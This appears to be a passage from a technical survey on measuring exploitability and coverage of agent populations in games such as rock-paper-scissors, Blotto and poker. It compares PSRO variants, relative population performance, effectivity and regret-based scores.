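| **PopRL** | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| **Chinchilla (70 billion parameters)** | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| **Regret minimizer** | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| **Q-learning, last ten rounds** | −0.52 | 8.62 | −9.14 |
| **Q-learning, last round only** | −531.28 | 994.54 | −1,525.82 |

The paper reports an aggregate score of 8.10 for the ten-round Q-learner, but subtracting the paper's own figures gives −9.14. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the score as −9.1.

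The ten-round Q-learner has the lowest exploitability in the table, but this is weak evidence of skill. Its score is close to the uniform agent's spurious 9.31, so differences of a few points at this level may mean nothing. Its return is also close to zero, as expected if it had learned to play almost at random.

No learning agent had a higher aggregate score than either of the two competition winners. PopRL came closest, but it had the advantage of training against the same bots used to score it. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much this can matter using a related agent. Its return was about 220 when it trained and played against all 43 bots, but averaged only 120 to 130 across 50 splits in which it trained against 33 bots and played the other ten.

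More recent work on the same benchmark also fell short of the competition winners. Hennes and colleagues had a language model write strategies as computer code and added each one to a growing population, as in PSRO. Their best version had an aggregate score of 122.1, compared with −532.1 for ordinary PSRO with neural networks. In another version, the model wrote programs without any information about the opponents. These programs won 135.3 points on average but lost 614.2 to their toughest opponent, a weakness not visible in the average.

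### How much the bots found

To check the population itself, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each of the 43 bots and kept the best result. Half used Q-learning and half used IMPALA, a reinforcement learning method for neural networks. Training took millions of matches, whereas playing one bot against the whole population takes 43,000, at 1,000 per opponent.

The within-population scores ranged from 1.2 for randbot to 1,000, with a mean of 316.1. The trained exploiters averaged 420.3, so the population found 75.2% of the exploitability that training found. For most bots, the share was between 50% and 100%. Lanctot and colleagues used the within-population measure for the rest of their study because it found this much of the exploitability and takes much less computation.

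The 75.2% is one average divided by the other, so it mostly reflects the bots that lose heavily. Suppose the population finds all 1,000 points of exploitability in one bot but only 10 of 20 in another. Dividing the averages gives 99%, even though the population missed half of the second bot's exploitability. The overall percentage can therefore be high even when relative errors are large for strong agents, whose exploitability is small.

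The trained exploiters also provide only a lower bound on full exploitability, so the population's share of it may be smaller than 75.2%. Full exploitability is easy to work out for a few bots, such as pibot, which plays the same sequence every time and so loses all 1,000 rounds to an opponent that knows the sequence. The best of the 43 bots wins only 81, or about 8%. The benchmark therefore ranks pibot 18th, just behind randbot, although pibot is completely exploitable and randbot is not exploitable at all. Textbot also plays a fixed sequence, derived from the competition rules, and loses only 185 of a possible 1,000.

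### Why this population does well

Exploitation is unusually simple in rock-paper-scissors, because anyone who can predict the next move knows how to beat it. Many of the 43 bots are general-purpose predictors with 1,000 rounds to pick up a pattern, so a single bot can exploit many different agents. Different bots also share some patterns. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the moves of 30 bots, then tested it on games between the remaining bots. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the bots it had trained on and about 33% for random guessing.

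The bots are also varied, since different programmers wrote most of them independently. Even the weak ones can be useful. Antiflatbot has the lowest population return, but it is designed to exploit one other bot, flatbot3, as much as possible. A researcher who kept only the strongest programs would lose it, and one who skipped matches between bots with very different ratings might lose it too.

The comparison may still overstate how well the population finds weaknesses, because the same 43 bots served as both the exploiters and the agents under test. Some of them target each other directly. Mod1bot, for example, assumes that its opponent plays like predbot. An agent from outside these competitions may have weaknesses that none of the programmers anticipated, and the 75.2% does not measure how many of those the bots would find.

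We have little reason to expect the same percentage in other games. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on having bots that can exploit the mistakes agents actually make, and that each new game would need its own set of bots. In a more complicated game, predicting the opponent's next move may not be enough, because the exploiter also has to plan a long sequence of moves that takes advantage of the prediction. In poker and Go, researchers have had to train exploiters to find some of the worst weaknesses.

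Hennes and colleagues used a much smaller population for Leduc poker, which made the measure narrow. They scored agents over 100-hand matches against a near-equilibrium player, a player that always calls and a player that always folds when it can. The worst result always came against the near-equilibrium player. The other two are too passive to exploit most mistakes, and the near-equilibrium player does not adapt to its opponent's habits. An agent could therefore show low exploitability in this test and still lose heavily to an opponent that studied its play.

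A researcher who wants to use a population in another game can repeat the comparison on a sample of agents, training exploiters against each and checking what share of the exploiters' winnings the population's best strategy achieves. This takes much less compute than training exploiters against every agent, although the share may differ for agents unlike those in the sample.

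## Comparing two populations of agents

The 43 rock-paper-scissors bots came from public competitions. Few games have a collection like this, so researchers usually train a population instead. Different training methods produce different populations. Relative population performance, introduced by Balduzzi and colleagues, is one way to compare two of them.

### How PSRO builds a population

A widely used training method is PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It starts with a small population, often a single agent that moves at random, and repeats four steps:

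1. Play the members against each other and record their average payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of members, for example an equilibrium.
3. Train a new agent to earn as much as possible against that mixture. Because the mixture stays fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can do this.
4. Add the new agent to the population.

The loop ends when training can't find an agent that gains anything against the mixture, or when the computing budget runs out.

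In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with only rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the payoff table. The equilibrium of the table for rock and paper is all paper, so the next agent is scissors. With all three strategies, the equilibrium is the uniform mixture. No strategy gains anything against it, so the loop stops.

This example uses exact payoffs and exact best responses, as in an older method called double oracle. In a game with finitely many strategies, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it did here. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Play PSRO* that the current population's equilibrium mixture can be arbitrarily exploitable until double oracle finishes.

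In a large game, PSRO stops long before it has covered every strategy. Its new agents may also fall short of best responses, because it is hard to tell whether training has found the best strategy or only stalled. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) note in *NeuPL* that researchers therefore often cut training off on a fixed schedule, which leaves undertrained agents in the population.

Populations built this way can still be large and strong. The StarCraft program AlphaStar came from a league of nearly a thousand agents, trained by a method similar to PSRO. The two sides can also be different kinds of things. *COvolve* (2026) applies the loop to a contest between agents and the environments that challenge them, both written by language models.

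### Which opponents to train against

The mixture chosen in step 2 determines which weaknesses the new agent learns to exploit. The simplest choice is to train only against the newest agent, as in self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, this training cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors.

Nash response, which trains the new agent against the equilibrium mixture, avoids this but leaves out members with zero probability in the equilibrium. When the population is rock and paper, the new agent faces only paper, so training doesn't penalize scissors for losing to rock. Lanctot and colleagues reduce this problem by giving every member at least a small probability.

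Another option is to train against all members equally, as in a classical method called fictitious play. This avoids the games needed to fill a payoff table, but it can be slower to find new strategies. Starting from rock, it first adds paper. Against half rock and half paper, paper earns 0.5 and scissors earns 0, so it adds a second copy of paper. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors both earn 1/3, so it adds scissors on the third or fourth addition, while Nash response adds scissors on the second.

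Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that no rule based only on the population's payoff table works well in every game. For any such rule and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must add all N strategies first. This can happen even when the game isn't hard. For example, in a game with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, the rule could need 99 additions, while a rule with access to the full game's payoffs could finish in five.

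Nash response can also stop too early to produce strong exploiters, as Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out. In the disc game, where each strategy is a point in a disc, the centre earns zero against everything and is the equilibrium. A uniform mixture of three agents spaced equally on a small circle around the centre is equivalent to the centre. No strategy gains anything against that mixture, so Nash response stops, even though agents nearer the rim would exploit most opponents far better.

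Their alternative, rectified Nash response, trains each member that has positive probability in the equilibrium, but only against the members it beats or ties, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. The aim is to make each agent better at what it already does well. In the disc game, the three agents all move outwards if each trains against the one it beats, but they would move inwards and become weaker exploiters if each trained against the one that beats it.

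Ignoring the opponents that beat an agent can also cause PSRO to miss an important strategy. *Pipeline PSRO* (McAleer, Fox and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that beats each of the other three by 2/5. Starting from rock, rectified Nash response adds paper and then scissors. Rock now trains against rock and scissors, the two strategies it beats or ties. Against an equal mixture of them, rock earns 1/2 and the fourth strategy earns 2/5, so rock is already the best response. Paper and scissors are likewise already best responses to the mixtures they train against, so the loop stops without finding the fourth strategy. Nash response would find it immediately, because it earns 2/5 against the uniform mixture of all three while the others earn zero.

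Balduzzi and colleagues also write their rule as a formula that keeps all the opponents but counts losses as zero. With this formula, the fourth strategy earns 2/5 and rock only 1/3, so training would find the fourth strategy. But it would still miss a fourth strategy that beat the others by only 3/10. McAleer and Fox's team also tested rectified Nash response on randomly generated games and found that it rarely came close to an equilibrium.

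### Relative population performance

To compare two populations P and Q, a researcher plays every member of P against every member of Q and records the average payoffs to P's side. The resulting table is a zero-sum game in which one player picks a mixture from P and the other picks a mixture from Q. Relative population performance is the value of this game:

v(P, Q) = max over mixtures p of P of ( min over q in Q of u(p, q) )

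If v(P, Q) is positive, P has a mixture that beats every member of Q on average. If it is negative, Q has such a mixture against P. Comparing two populations of 50 agents each requires 2,500 pairings, or 2.5 million games at 1,000 games per pairing.

Suppose P contains rock and paper, and Q contains all three moves. P's player has to choose how often to play each:

| P's mixture | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst result |
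|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **1/2 rock, 1/2 paper** | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| **1/3 rock, 2/3 paper** | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| **All paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If x is the probability of rock, the mixture earns −x against paper and 2x − 1 against scissors. Increasing x lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal, at x = 1/3. The value is therefore −1/3. Q's player can prevent P from doing better by playing paper 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3 of the time, since both rock and paper then lose 1/3 on average.

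Balduzzi and colleagues prove three properties of the measure. First, it does not depend on which equilibrium the researcher finds. Suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. P's player can't gain by switching from p to p′ against q, so u(p′, q) ≤ u(p, q). Q's player can't gain by switching from q′ to q against p′, so u(p′, q′) ≤ u(p′, q). Together, these give u(p′, q′) ≤ u(p, q). The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives the reverse inequality, so the payoffs are equal.

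The measure also compares only each population's best agent when the game is monotonic, meaning the payoff always rises with the difference between two agents' ratings. If P's best agent has a rating of 7 and Q's best has a rating of 5, P's relative performance in a transitive game is 2. Adding a hundred weak agents to either population would lower its average score but leave the relative performance unchanged.

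Expanding a population's span, the set of all mixtures of its members, can't lower its relative performance. If Q's span contains P's, Q's player can copy anything P's player does, so v(P, Q) is at most zero and Q does at least as well as P against any third population. For example, adding scissors to {rock, paper} raises its relative performance against all three moves from −1/3 to 0. Nash response expands the span whenever it adds an agent that beats the equilibrium mixture, because no mixture of the existing members can beat the equilibrium mixture.

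This last property does not rank all populations from worst to best, because populations whose spans are not nested can form cycles, just as individual strategies can. For example, three populations that contain only rock, only paper and only scissors form the same cycle as the moves themselves.

### The link to restricted exploitability

If P contains only one agent π, there is no mixture to choose. The other side picks the member of Q that does best against π, so in a symmetric zero-sum game with a baseline of zero:

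v({π}, Q) = min over q in Q of u(π, q) = −(restricted exploitability of π against Q)

Always-rock therefore has a relative performance of −1 against the three moves, because its restricted exploitability is 1. If P has more members, v(P, Q) is minus the lowest restricted exploitability of any mixture of them. For {rock, paper} against the three moves, the lowest restricted exploitability is 1/3, so v(P, Q) is −1/3. If Q contains every strategy in the game, the measure becomes population effectivity, which the next section covers.

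Relative population performance assumes that each side knows the other population and chooses its mixture accordingly. Liu, Marris and colleagues use the example of {rock, paper} against {scissors}, where the first population wins every game by always playing rock. But if its player didn't know the opposing population and used the equilibrium of the game restricted to its own strategies, it would always play paper and lose every game. A high score therefore shows that a population contains a good mixture against this rival, but not that its player would know to use it.

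For the same reason, growth in the span does not guarantee a less exploitable equilibrium mixture. As PSRO adds agents, the best mixture available against a given rival can never get worse, but the equilibrium mixture of the population's own table can become more exploitable because it takes no account of opponents outside the population.

### Populations that tie but exploit differently

Two populations can also have a relative performance of zero when they differ greatly in how well they exploit other agents. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with several rock-paper-scissors populations in the disc game, arranged in circles of different sizes around the centre. In each population, the uniform mixture equals the centre and scores zero against everything, so every pair of populations has a relative performance of zero.

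Suppose the disc has a radius of 1, with the inner population 0.3 from the centre and the outer population 0.9 from it. Take an agent 0.5 from the centre whose best response lies in the same direction as one member of each population. Against this agent, the best response earns 0.5, the outer member earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the inner member earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Measuring against the outer population therefore captures 90% of the agent's exploitability, compared with 30% for the inner population.

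The gap can be even wider in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. A population containing only the uniform player ties with {rock, paper, scissors}, with a relative performance of zero. But always-rock has a restricted exploitability of 1 when {rock, paper, scissors} is the reference population, whereas every agent, including always-rock, has a restricted exploitability of 0 when the reference population contains only the uniform player.

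These populations tie because the measure depends on what each can guarantee against an opponent who makes the best possible choice. Real opponents often play far from an equilibrium. In *Simplex Neural Population Learning*, Liu, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) found that the equilibrium mixture could be far from optimal in running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around a map collecting items. An agent trained to treat every opponent in the population as equally likely, and to adjust to what it saw during play, was often highly effective.

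Balduzzi and colleagues propose a second measure, effective diversity, to capture the difference between the inner and outer populations. Let p be an equilibrium mixture of the population's own payoff table, with probability pᵢ on member i. If there are several equilibria, they use the one that spreads the probability most evenly. Effective diversity is:

d(P) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(u(i, j), 0)

Effective diversity equals half the average winning margin between two members drawn from the equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, each move has a probability of 1/3, so two draws differ two-thirds of the time. The average margin is therefore 2/3, and the effective diversity is 1/3. In the disc game, the effective diversity is about 0.23 for the outer population and 0.026 for the inner one.

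Agents with no probability in the equilibrium contribute nothing to effective diversity, so if one agent beats all the others, the effective diversity is zero, however varied the rest are. Balduzzi and colleagues intend this, because they don't want to reward a population for containing agents that lose in new ways. But a weak agent may still be the only one that exploits a particular opponent, as antiflatbot was designed to do among the 43 bots.

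Adding a strong agent can therefore lower effective diversity while making the reference population better. In McAleer and Fox's four-strategy game, {rock, paper, scissors} has an effective diversity of 1/3. Adding the fourth strategy, which beats the other three, reduces it to zero. Yet the uniform mixture of rock, paper and scissors has an exploitability of 2/5 relative to the larger population and zero relative to the smaller one. Effective diversity is also a poor guide to how close a population is to an equilibrium. Yao and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to several diversity measures, according to the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles*.

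### The Blotto and Lotto experiments

Balduzzi and colleagues used relative population performance to compare self-play with the three forms of PSRO in two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A 5–5–0 split beats 4–1–5, which beats 6–0–4, which beats 5–5–0.

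Differentiable Lotto is a continuous game with nine customers at random points in a square. Each player places several servers in the square and divides one unit of weight among them. Each customer divides its demand among the servers, giving more to nearer ones, and a player's payoff depends on how much demand its servers attract compared with the opponent's. The rules fix how spread out each player's servers must be, so players can't bunch them all together or scatter them without limit.

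The Blotto results cover 1,000 games and the Lotto results 500. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each method the same number of calls to the routine that trains a new agent, then compared the resulting populations. They did not count the computation needed to fill in the payoff tables, which was small for populations of this size.

Rectified Nash response had positive relative performance against each of the other methods over a wide range of budgets. Nash response and uniform response did about equally well, and self-play did worst. In Lotto, rectified Nash response was also the only method that increased the population's span at every step, as measured by area in a two-dimensional summary of the payoffs.

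Self-play normally produces one final agent, so the researchers compared that agent with whole populations, which partly explains self-play's poor result. In Blotto, an opponent can always beat an agent that uses the same split every time. The opponent gives up the area where the agent placed the most coins and outbids it by one coin in each of the other two. A population can avoid this by mixing several splits.

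When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents that self-play had produced during training, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto, it slightly outperformed both Nash response and uniform response. The ranking of training methods therefore depended on whether the population included earlier agents.

### What a win shows about unseen opponents

A positive relative performance guarantees a result only against members of the rival population and mixtures of them. In the three-strategy game from Wang, Ma and Wellman, for instance, {a2} beats {a1}, although a2 is more exploitable than a1 in the full game.

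The same can happen when comparing training methods. In the four-strategy game, rectified Nash response stops with rock, paper and scissors. This population would beat any rival with only one or two of those moves and tie with a rival that had all three. Against a rival that also had the fourth strategy, its relative performance would be −2/5. Its weakness therefore shows up only if another method has found the fourth strategy.

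If the winning population's span contains the rival's, the winner also does at least as well as the rival against every possible third population. But a win doesn't show that the winner's span contains the rival's. For example, paper beats rock, but its span doesn't contain rock, and it does worse than rock against scissors. Populations from separate training runs in a complex game are unlikely to have nested spans, although adding all of the rival's agents to the winner ensures that they do.

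Populations trained in similar ways may also have the same blind spots. Liu and colleagues compared PSRO populations of eight agents with a NeuPL population limited to eight on running-with-scissors. NeuPL represents a whole population in one neural network so that its agents can share skills. The NeuPL population won, even when the PSRO agents had received twice as much training. But all the populations started from the same initial agent and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

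In another experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues trained new exploiters against equilibrium mixtures of the first two, four or seven agents in a NeuPL population. Exploiters that started from scratch learned to beat the two-agent mixture, but not the four- or seven-agent mixtures, despite long training. Exploiters that started with some of the skills learned by the NeuPL network succeeded against all three. The larger mixtures were therefore exploitable, but comparing them with a rival population of agents trained from scratch would probably not have revealed this.

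Liu and colleagues also compared NeuPL populations of different maximum sizes with each other. Larger populations were harder to exploit, but allowing more than eight agents made little difference. This could mean that the game has few important strategies left to discover, or that NeuPL has trouble finding them. Liu and colleagues suggest something closer to the second explanation. Comparing NeuPL populations only with each other can't show which explanation is right, because a strategy that NeuPL never finds would be missing from all of them.

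A win is more informative when the rivals come from different training methods, starting agents and learning algorithms, because they are less likely to share gaps. Researchers can also pool the strategies from every method into a combined game and test each population against the whole pool, though this leaves out strategies that no method found.

In a small game, a researcher can compute each population's worst-case result against every possible strategy, without relying on rival populations. For example, there are only 66 ways to divide 10 coins among three areas in Blotto, and every strategy is one of these splits or a mixture of them. Differentiable Lotto has infinitely many strategies, so no finite table can provide the same check.

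## How well a population covers the whole game

Comparing two populations can't expose a weakness that neither can exploit. To look for such weaknesses, researchers can let the opponent use any strategy in the game, while the population's player still has to choose a mixture of its members. This is the reverse of restricted exploitability, which limits the exploiter.

The resulting score describes the population as a whole, not any one agent in it. Computing it requires finding best responses among all strategies in the game, which restricted exploitability avoids.

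### Population effectivity

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, define the population effectivity of P as the payoff that its best mixture guarantees against every strategy:

effectivity of P = max over mixtures p of P of ( min over all strategies q of u(p, q) )

The effectivity of P equals its relative population performance against a population that contains every strategy in the game. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it is never above zero, and it is zero exactly when some mixture of strategies in P is an equilibrium strategy of the full game. If P has only one member, its effectivity is minus that agent's full exploitability. For {rock, paper} in rock-paper-scissors, the effectivity is −1/3, as calculated earlier.

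Liu, Jia and colleagues introduced effectivity because the usual alternative, the exploitability of the population's own equilibrium, can be misleading. In their example, player 1 has rock, paper and scissors, and player 2 has only rock. The equilibrium of this restricted game is paper against rock. In the full game, each of these strategies loses 1 to its best response, so the two players contribute equally to a NashConv of 2. But effectivity is 0 for player 1, who has every strategy in the game, and −1 for player 2.

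Adding a strategy can't lower a population's effectivity, even when it makes the equilibrium more exploitable. Suppose a population's only member plays rock half the time and scissors half the time. Rock earns 1/2 against it, so the effectivity is −1/2. If we add always-rock, the new member beats the old one by 1/2, and the equilibrium of the table becomes all rock, which loses 1 to paper. The population now also has a better mixture, which uses the old member 2/3 of the time and always-rock 1/3 of the time. Overall, this plays rock 2/3 of the time and scissors 1/3, and it never loses more than 1/3 on average. The effectivity therefore rises to −1/3 while the equilibrium's exploitability doubles from 1/2 to 1. (The paper's appendix has a similar example that adds scissors, but its figures require rock.)

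### The minimum-regret constrained profile

An older measure uses regret instead of a guaranteed payoff. Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman (2010), in *Strategy Exploration in Empirical Games*, studied how to choose the next strategy to add to an empirical game. They used the minimum-regret constrained profile, described earlier, whose total regret is:

least total regret = min over combinations σ of mixtures from the population of ( Σᵢ regret of player i in σ )

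Wang, Ma and Wellman recommend judging a population by the lowest regret the players can achieve with mixtures of its strategies, where each player's regret is measured against every strategy in the full game. This minimum can't rise as the population grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the population contains a Nash equilibrium of the full game. Unlike effectivity, it also applies to general-sum games and games with more than two players.

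In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, the two measures carry the same information. Let E(p) be the full exploitability of mixture p.

1. If the players use mixtures p and q, their current payoffs cancel, so the total regret is E(p) + E(q). Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A-PSRO*, prove the equivalent result for two-player zero-sum games in general, using each strategy's worst-case payoff.
2. E(p) doesn't depend on q, and E(q) doesn't depend on p. Each player can therefore minimize their own term separately, and both reach the same minimum because they have the same population.
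3. A mixture's worst-case payoff is −E(p), so the mixture with the lowest exploitability is also the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. Its exploitability is minus the population's effectivity.

The least total regret is therefore −2 times the effectivity. For {rock, paper}, this regret is 2/3. In a general-sum game the current payoffs don't cancel, so this calculation doesn't apply.

Zhang and colleagues use a third version, population exploitability, which averages the players' regrets instead of adding them up. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it equals minus the effectivity. Zhang and colleagues abbreviate it to "PE", and Liu, Jia and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their measure, but a higher number is worse for population exploitability and better for Liu, Jia and colleagues' measure.

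### One population with three scores

Calculating the least total regret means searching over mixtures, so many studies pick one mixture by a fixed rule and report its regret instead. Wang, Ma and Wellman call this solver-based regret, where the solver is the rule that picks a mixture from the population's payoff table. An example from their paper shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The game is symmetric and zero-sum, with these payoffs to the row player:

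| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **a2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **a3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Agent a2 beats both other agents, so in the full game's equilibrium both players choose a2. Suppose the population contains only a1 and a3. Against a mixture that plays a1 with probability x, a2 earns 0.1x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 1.9x, a3 earns 3x, and a1 earns at most zero.

- **The population's equilibrium.** Since a3 beats a1, the equilibrium is all a3, or x = 0. The best response is a2, which earns 2, so the two players' regrets add up to 4.
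- **The uniform mixture.** With x = 1/2, a2 earns 1.05 and a3 earns 1.5. The total regret is 3.
- **The best mixture.** Raising x lowers a2's payoff and raises a3's, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = 20/49, or about 0.41, where both earn 60/49. The total regret is 120/49, or about 2.45.

The population is the same in all three cases, but only the last figure measures what the population can achieve. That figure corresponds to an effectivity of about −1.22.

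### Scoring rival methods in the same way

These differences can distort comparisons between training methods. The usual practice has been to score each method by the mixture it trains against, so that the equilibrium mixture represents Nash response and the uniform mixture represents fictitious play. Wang, Ma and Wellman run both methods on the game above, starting from a1. Nash response adds a3 and then a2. Fictitious play adds a3, then a second copy of a3, and then a2. The total regrets are:

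| Population size, counting copies | Nash response, equilibrium mixture | Fictitious play, uniform mixture | Fictitious play, equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **2** | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 2.73 | 4 |
| **4** | 0 | 2.05 | 0 |

At size two, both methods have the same two strategies, but fictitious play appears better because it scores 3 and the other method scores 4. At size three, fictitious play has only added a copy of a strategy it already had, yet its score improves to 2.73. At size four, it has found the full game's equilibrium strategy, but its uniform mixture still has a regret of 2.05. Using the equilibrium mixture for both methods removes all three errors.

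From this, Wang, Ma and Wellman derive a consistency rule that researchers must score every method with the same solver, whatever mixture each method trains against. They found the same problem in a game with 100 strategies, where fictitious play seemed to do better than Nash response for about the first thirty steps because the scores came from different mixtures. By checking published code and reproducing results, they also found that earlier studies, including one from their own research group, had broken the rule.

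They then tested the rule in two small poker games. In Leduc poker, they compared Nash response with projected replicator dynamics (PRD), which gives every member of the population at least a small probability. PRD seemed to win clearly when they scored each method by its own mixture, but the two were almost tied when they used the equilibrium mixture for both.

The tie was also somewhat misleading. The equilibrium mixtures had high regret in the full game, so they were a poor measure of what either population could do. The PRD mixture had less regret, even on the population that Nash response had built. When the researchers used this mixture to score both methods, the two improved at a similar rate at first, and PRD later pulled ahead by less than the original comparison had suggested. Wang, Ma and Wellman therefore recommend trying several solvers and scoring every method with the one that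 gives the lowest regret. If no solver gives the lowest regret throughout training, they suggest using different solvers for different stages.

The opposite error occurred in Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The uniform mixture made fictitious play look slow, with regret still far from zero after a hundred steps. The equilibrium mixture gave much lower regret from about the twentieth step, because the population already contained the necessary strategies. In Leduc poker, by contrast, Nash response did better than fictitious play whichever mixture was used to score fictitious play.

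Self-play's solver would not work even if every study used it. It picks only the newest agent, so its regret gives no information about the rest of the population.

### Why the population's equilibrium can be a poor choice

An equilibrium of the population's table protects only against members of the population. In the game above, a3 beats a1 by 3, so the equilibrium gives a1 no weight. But the missing strategy, a2, earns 2 against a3 and only 0.1 against a1. Playing a1 some of the time therefore hedges against a2, although it looks like a mistake in a table without a2.

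Hu and colleagues point out that the equilibrium can even be more exploitable than a single member of the population. In the ranking-reversal game, the smaller table's equilibrium had more than twice the exploitability of the member it left out.

Wang, Ma and Wellman measured the difference on populations sampled from Kuhn poker. In the 15 populations of sizes five, seven and nine, the equilibrium's total regret averaged about 0.53, compared with 0.32 for the best mixture their search found. The two were almost equal in a couple of cases, but in one the equilibrium had a regret of 0.78 and the best mixture 0.30.

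The difference shrinks as a population approaches an equilibrium of the full game. In another test on a constructed game, both figures fell towards zero during training, but the best mixture's regret fell much more smoothly. The equilibrium's regret may therefore jump because the solver picks a different mixture, even though the population has become no worse.

### Errors in estimating coverage

If the payoffs of a two-player zero-sum game fit in a table, a researcher can calculate effectivity by listing the population's members in the rows and every strategy of the full game in the columns, then solving the table as an ordinary zero-sum game. Liu, Jia and colleagues did this for a table of 888 StarCraft agents trained by reinforcement learning. The result is exact for that table but doesn't account for StarCraft strategies outside the 888.

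In larger games, researchers have to train the opponent. Liu, Jia and colleagues keep the population fixed and use PSRO to build a second population against it, training each new exploiter for a set number of steps. They tested this in a game where each player picks a point on a plane with nine humps, and the payoff has both a transitive and a cyclic part. The results depended heavily on the training:

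| Training steps per exploiter | Standard PSRO population | Population trained for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | −0.02 | 0.41 |
| **15** | −0.31 | 0.12 |
| **25** | −0.55 | −0.12 |

The game is symmetric and zero-sum, so no population can have an effectivity above zero. The scores are positive only because the exploiters had too little training. More training could lower the final scores further, although the diverse population scored much higher at every level tested.

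Liu, Jia and colleagues considered best responses too inaccurate to use for a football simulation with 11 players on each side, so they reported goal differences against built-in bots of varying difficulty. This again limits the test to a fixed set of opponents.

Coverage looks better than it is when the exploiter is weak, and worse when the search for the best mixture is poor. In one of the Kuhn populations, an older search method returned a mixture with a regret of 0.83, although the population's equilibrium had only 0.71 and an improved search found 0.61. The search is hard because total regret can have several local minima. In two-player zero-sum games, however, every local minimum is global, and a linear program can find the best mixture if the full payoff table is available. When a large game requires approximating both the exploiter and the search, the two errors can partly cancel,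 so the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Training a population for coverage

Jordan and colleagues found that training against the minimum-regret profile, the best combination of mixtures a population offers, generally worked well in three test games. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023), however, Wang and Wellman reported that adding a strategy may barely change the best mixture, so the next round of training produces a strategy similar to the last. They did better than Nash response by training against mixtures with less full-game regret than the equilibrium, but minimizing regret fully didn't necessarily help further.

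Global PSRO, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead asks which new agent would most improve the population once added. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a set of mixtures of the current population. One is usually the equilibrium, and the rest are random.
2. Train a response to each mixture. A single neural network takes the mixture as an input and produces all the responses, which saves training separate networks.
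3. For each response, estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding it. One algorithm adjusts the mixture to lose as little as possible while another trains an exploiter against it.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the exploiter trained against its population's best mixture.

The random mixtures are useful because a best response usually stays the same over a region of mixtures. In the {a1, a3} example, the best response is a2 when a1's probability is below 20/49 and a3 when it is above. A uniformly random mixture therefore has about a 41% chance of leading to a2. Adding a2 would reduce the population exploitability from 1.22 to zero, while adding another copy of a3 would change nothing.

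Estimation errors can make a useless response look good, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to a response's score. The penalty can be larger when the population's best mixture uses that response less.

They also prove that the method avoids some of the worst cases for rules that rely only on the population's own payoff table. On those specially constructed games, if the full equilibrium uses S strategies and each round considers K mixtures, the expected number of additions with exact best responses is at most:

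2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1))

Here c is a lower bound on the chance that a random mixture leads to any particular missing equilibrium strategy. As K grows, the limit on additions approaches 2 + 2S. In the earlier 100-strategy example, where S is 3, this is 8 instead of 99. But c depends on the game and may be very small, in which case K would have to be very large.

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 16 mixtures per round in Leduc poker and gave every method the same number of game steps, including those that Global PSRO spent on choosing between responses. Their largest test was 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. After 153.6 million steps, the estimated population exploitabilities were:

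| Method | Estimated population exploitability |
|---|---|
| **Global PSRO** | 0.046 |
| **Best version of NeuPL** | 0.132 |
| **Anytime PSRO, which trains against the least exploitable mixture** | 0.191 |
| **Nash response** | 0.193 |
| **PRD** | 0.366 |

Global PSRO also did best in Leduc poker, the dice game Liar's Dice and a five-card version of Goofspiel. Nash response was competitive in Kuhn poker and sometimes slightly better, as expected in a game so small that a few strategies cover most of it. Since NeuPL also uses one network for many agents, sharing a network doesn't fully explain Global PSRO's advantage. Performance dropped most when the researchers chose among the responses at random or trained only against the equilibrium.

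The 13-card figures are averages of four runs, and they are estimates because computing exact best responses would have taken too long. True population exploitability can't rise as agents join the population, yet Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 partway through training. Errors of that size are too small to explain its final lead over Nash response. All the exploiters could still have missed the same weakness, in which case the true values would be higher. The method is limited to two-player zero-sum games for now, because population exploitability is harder to compute in other games.

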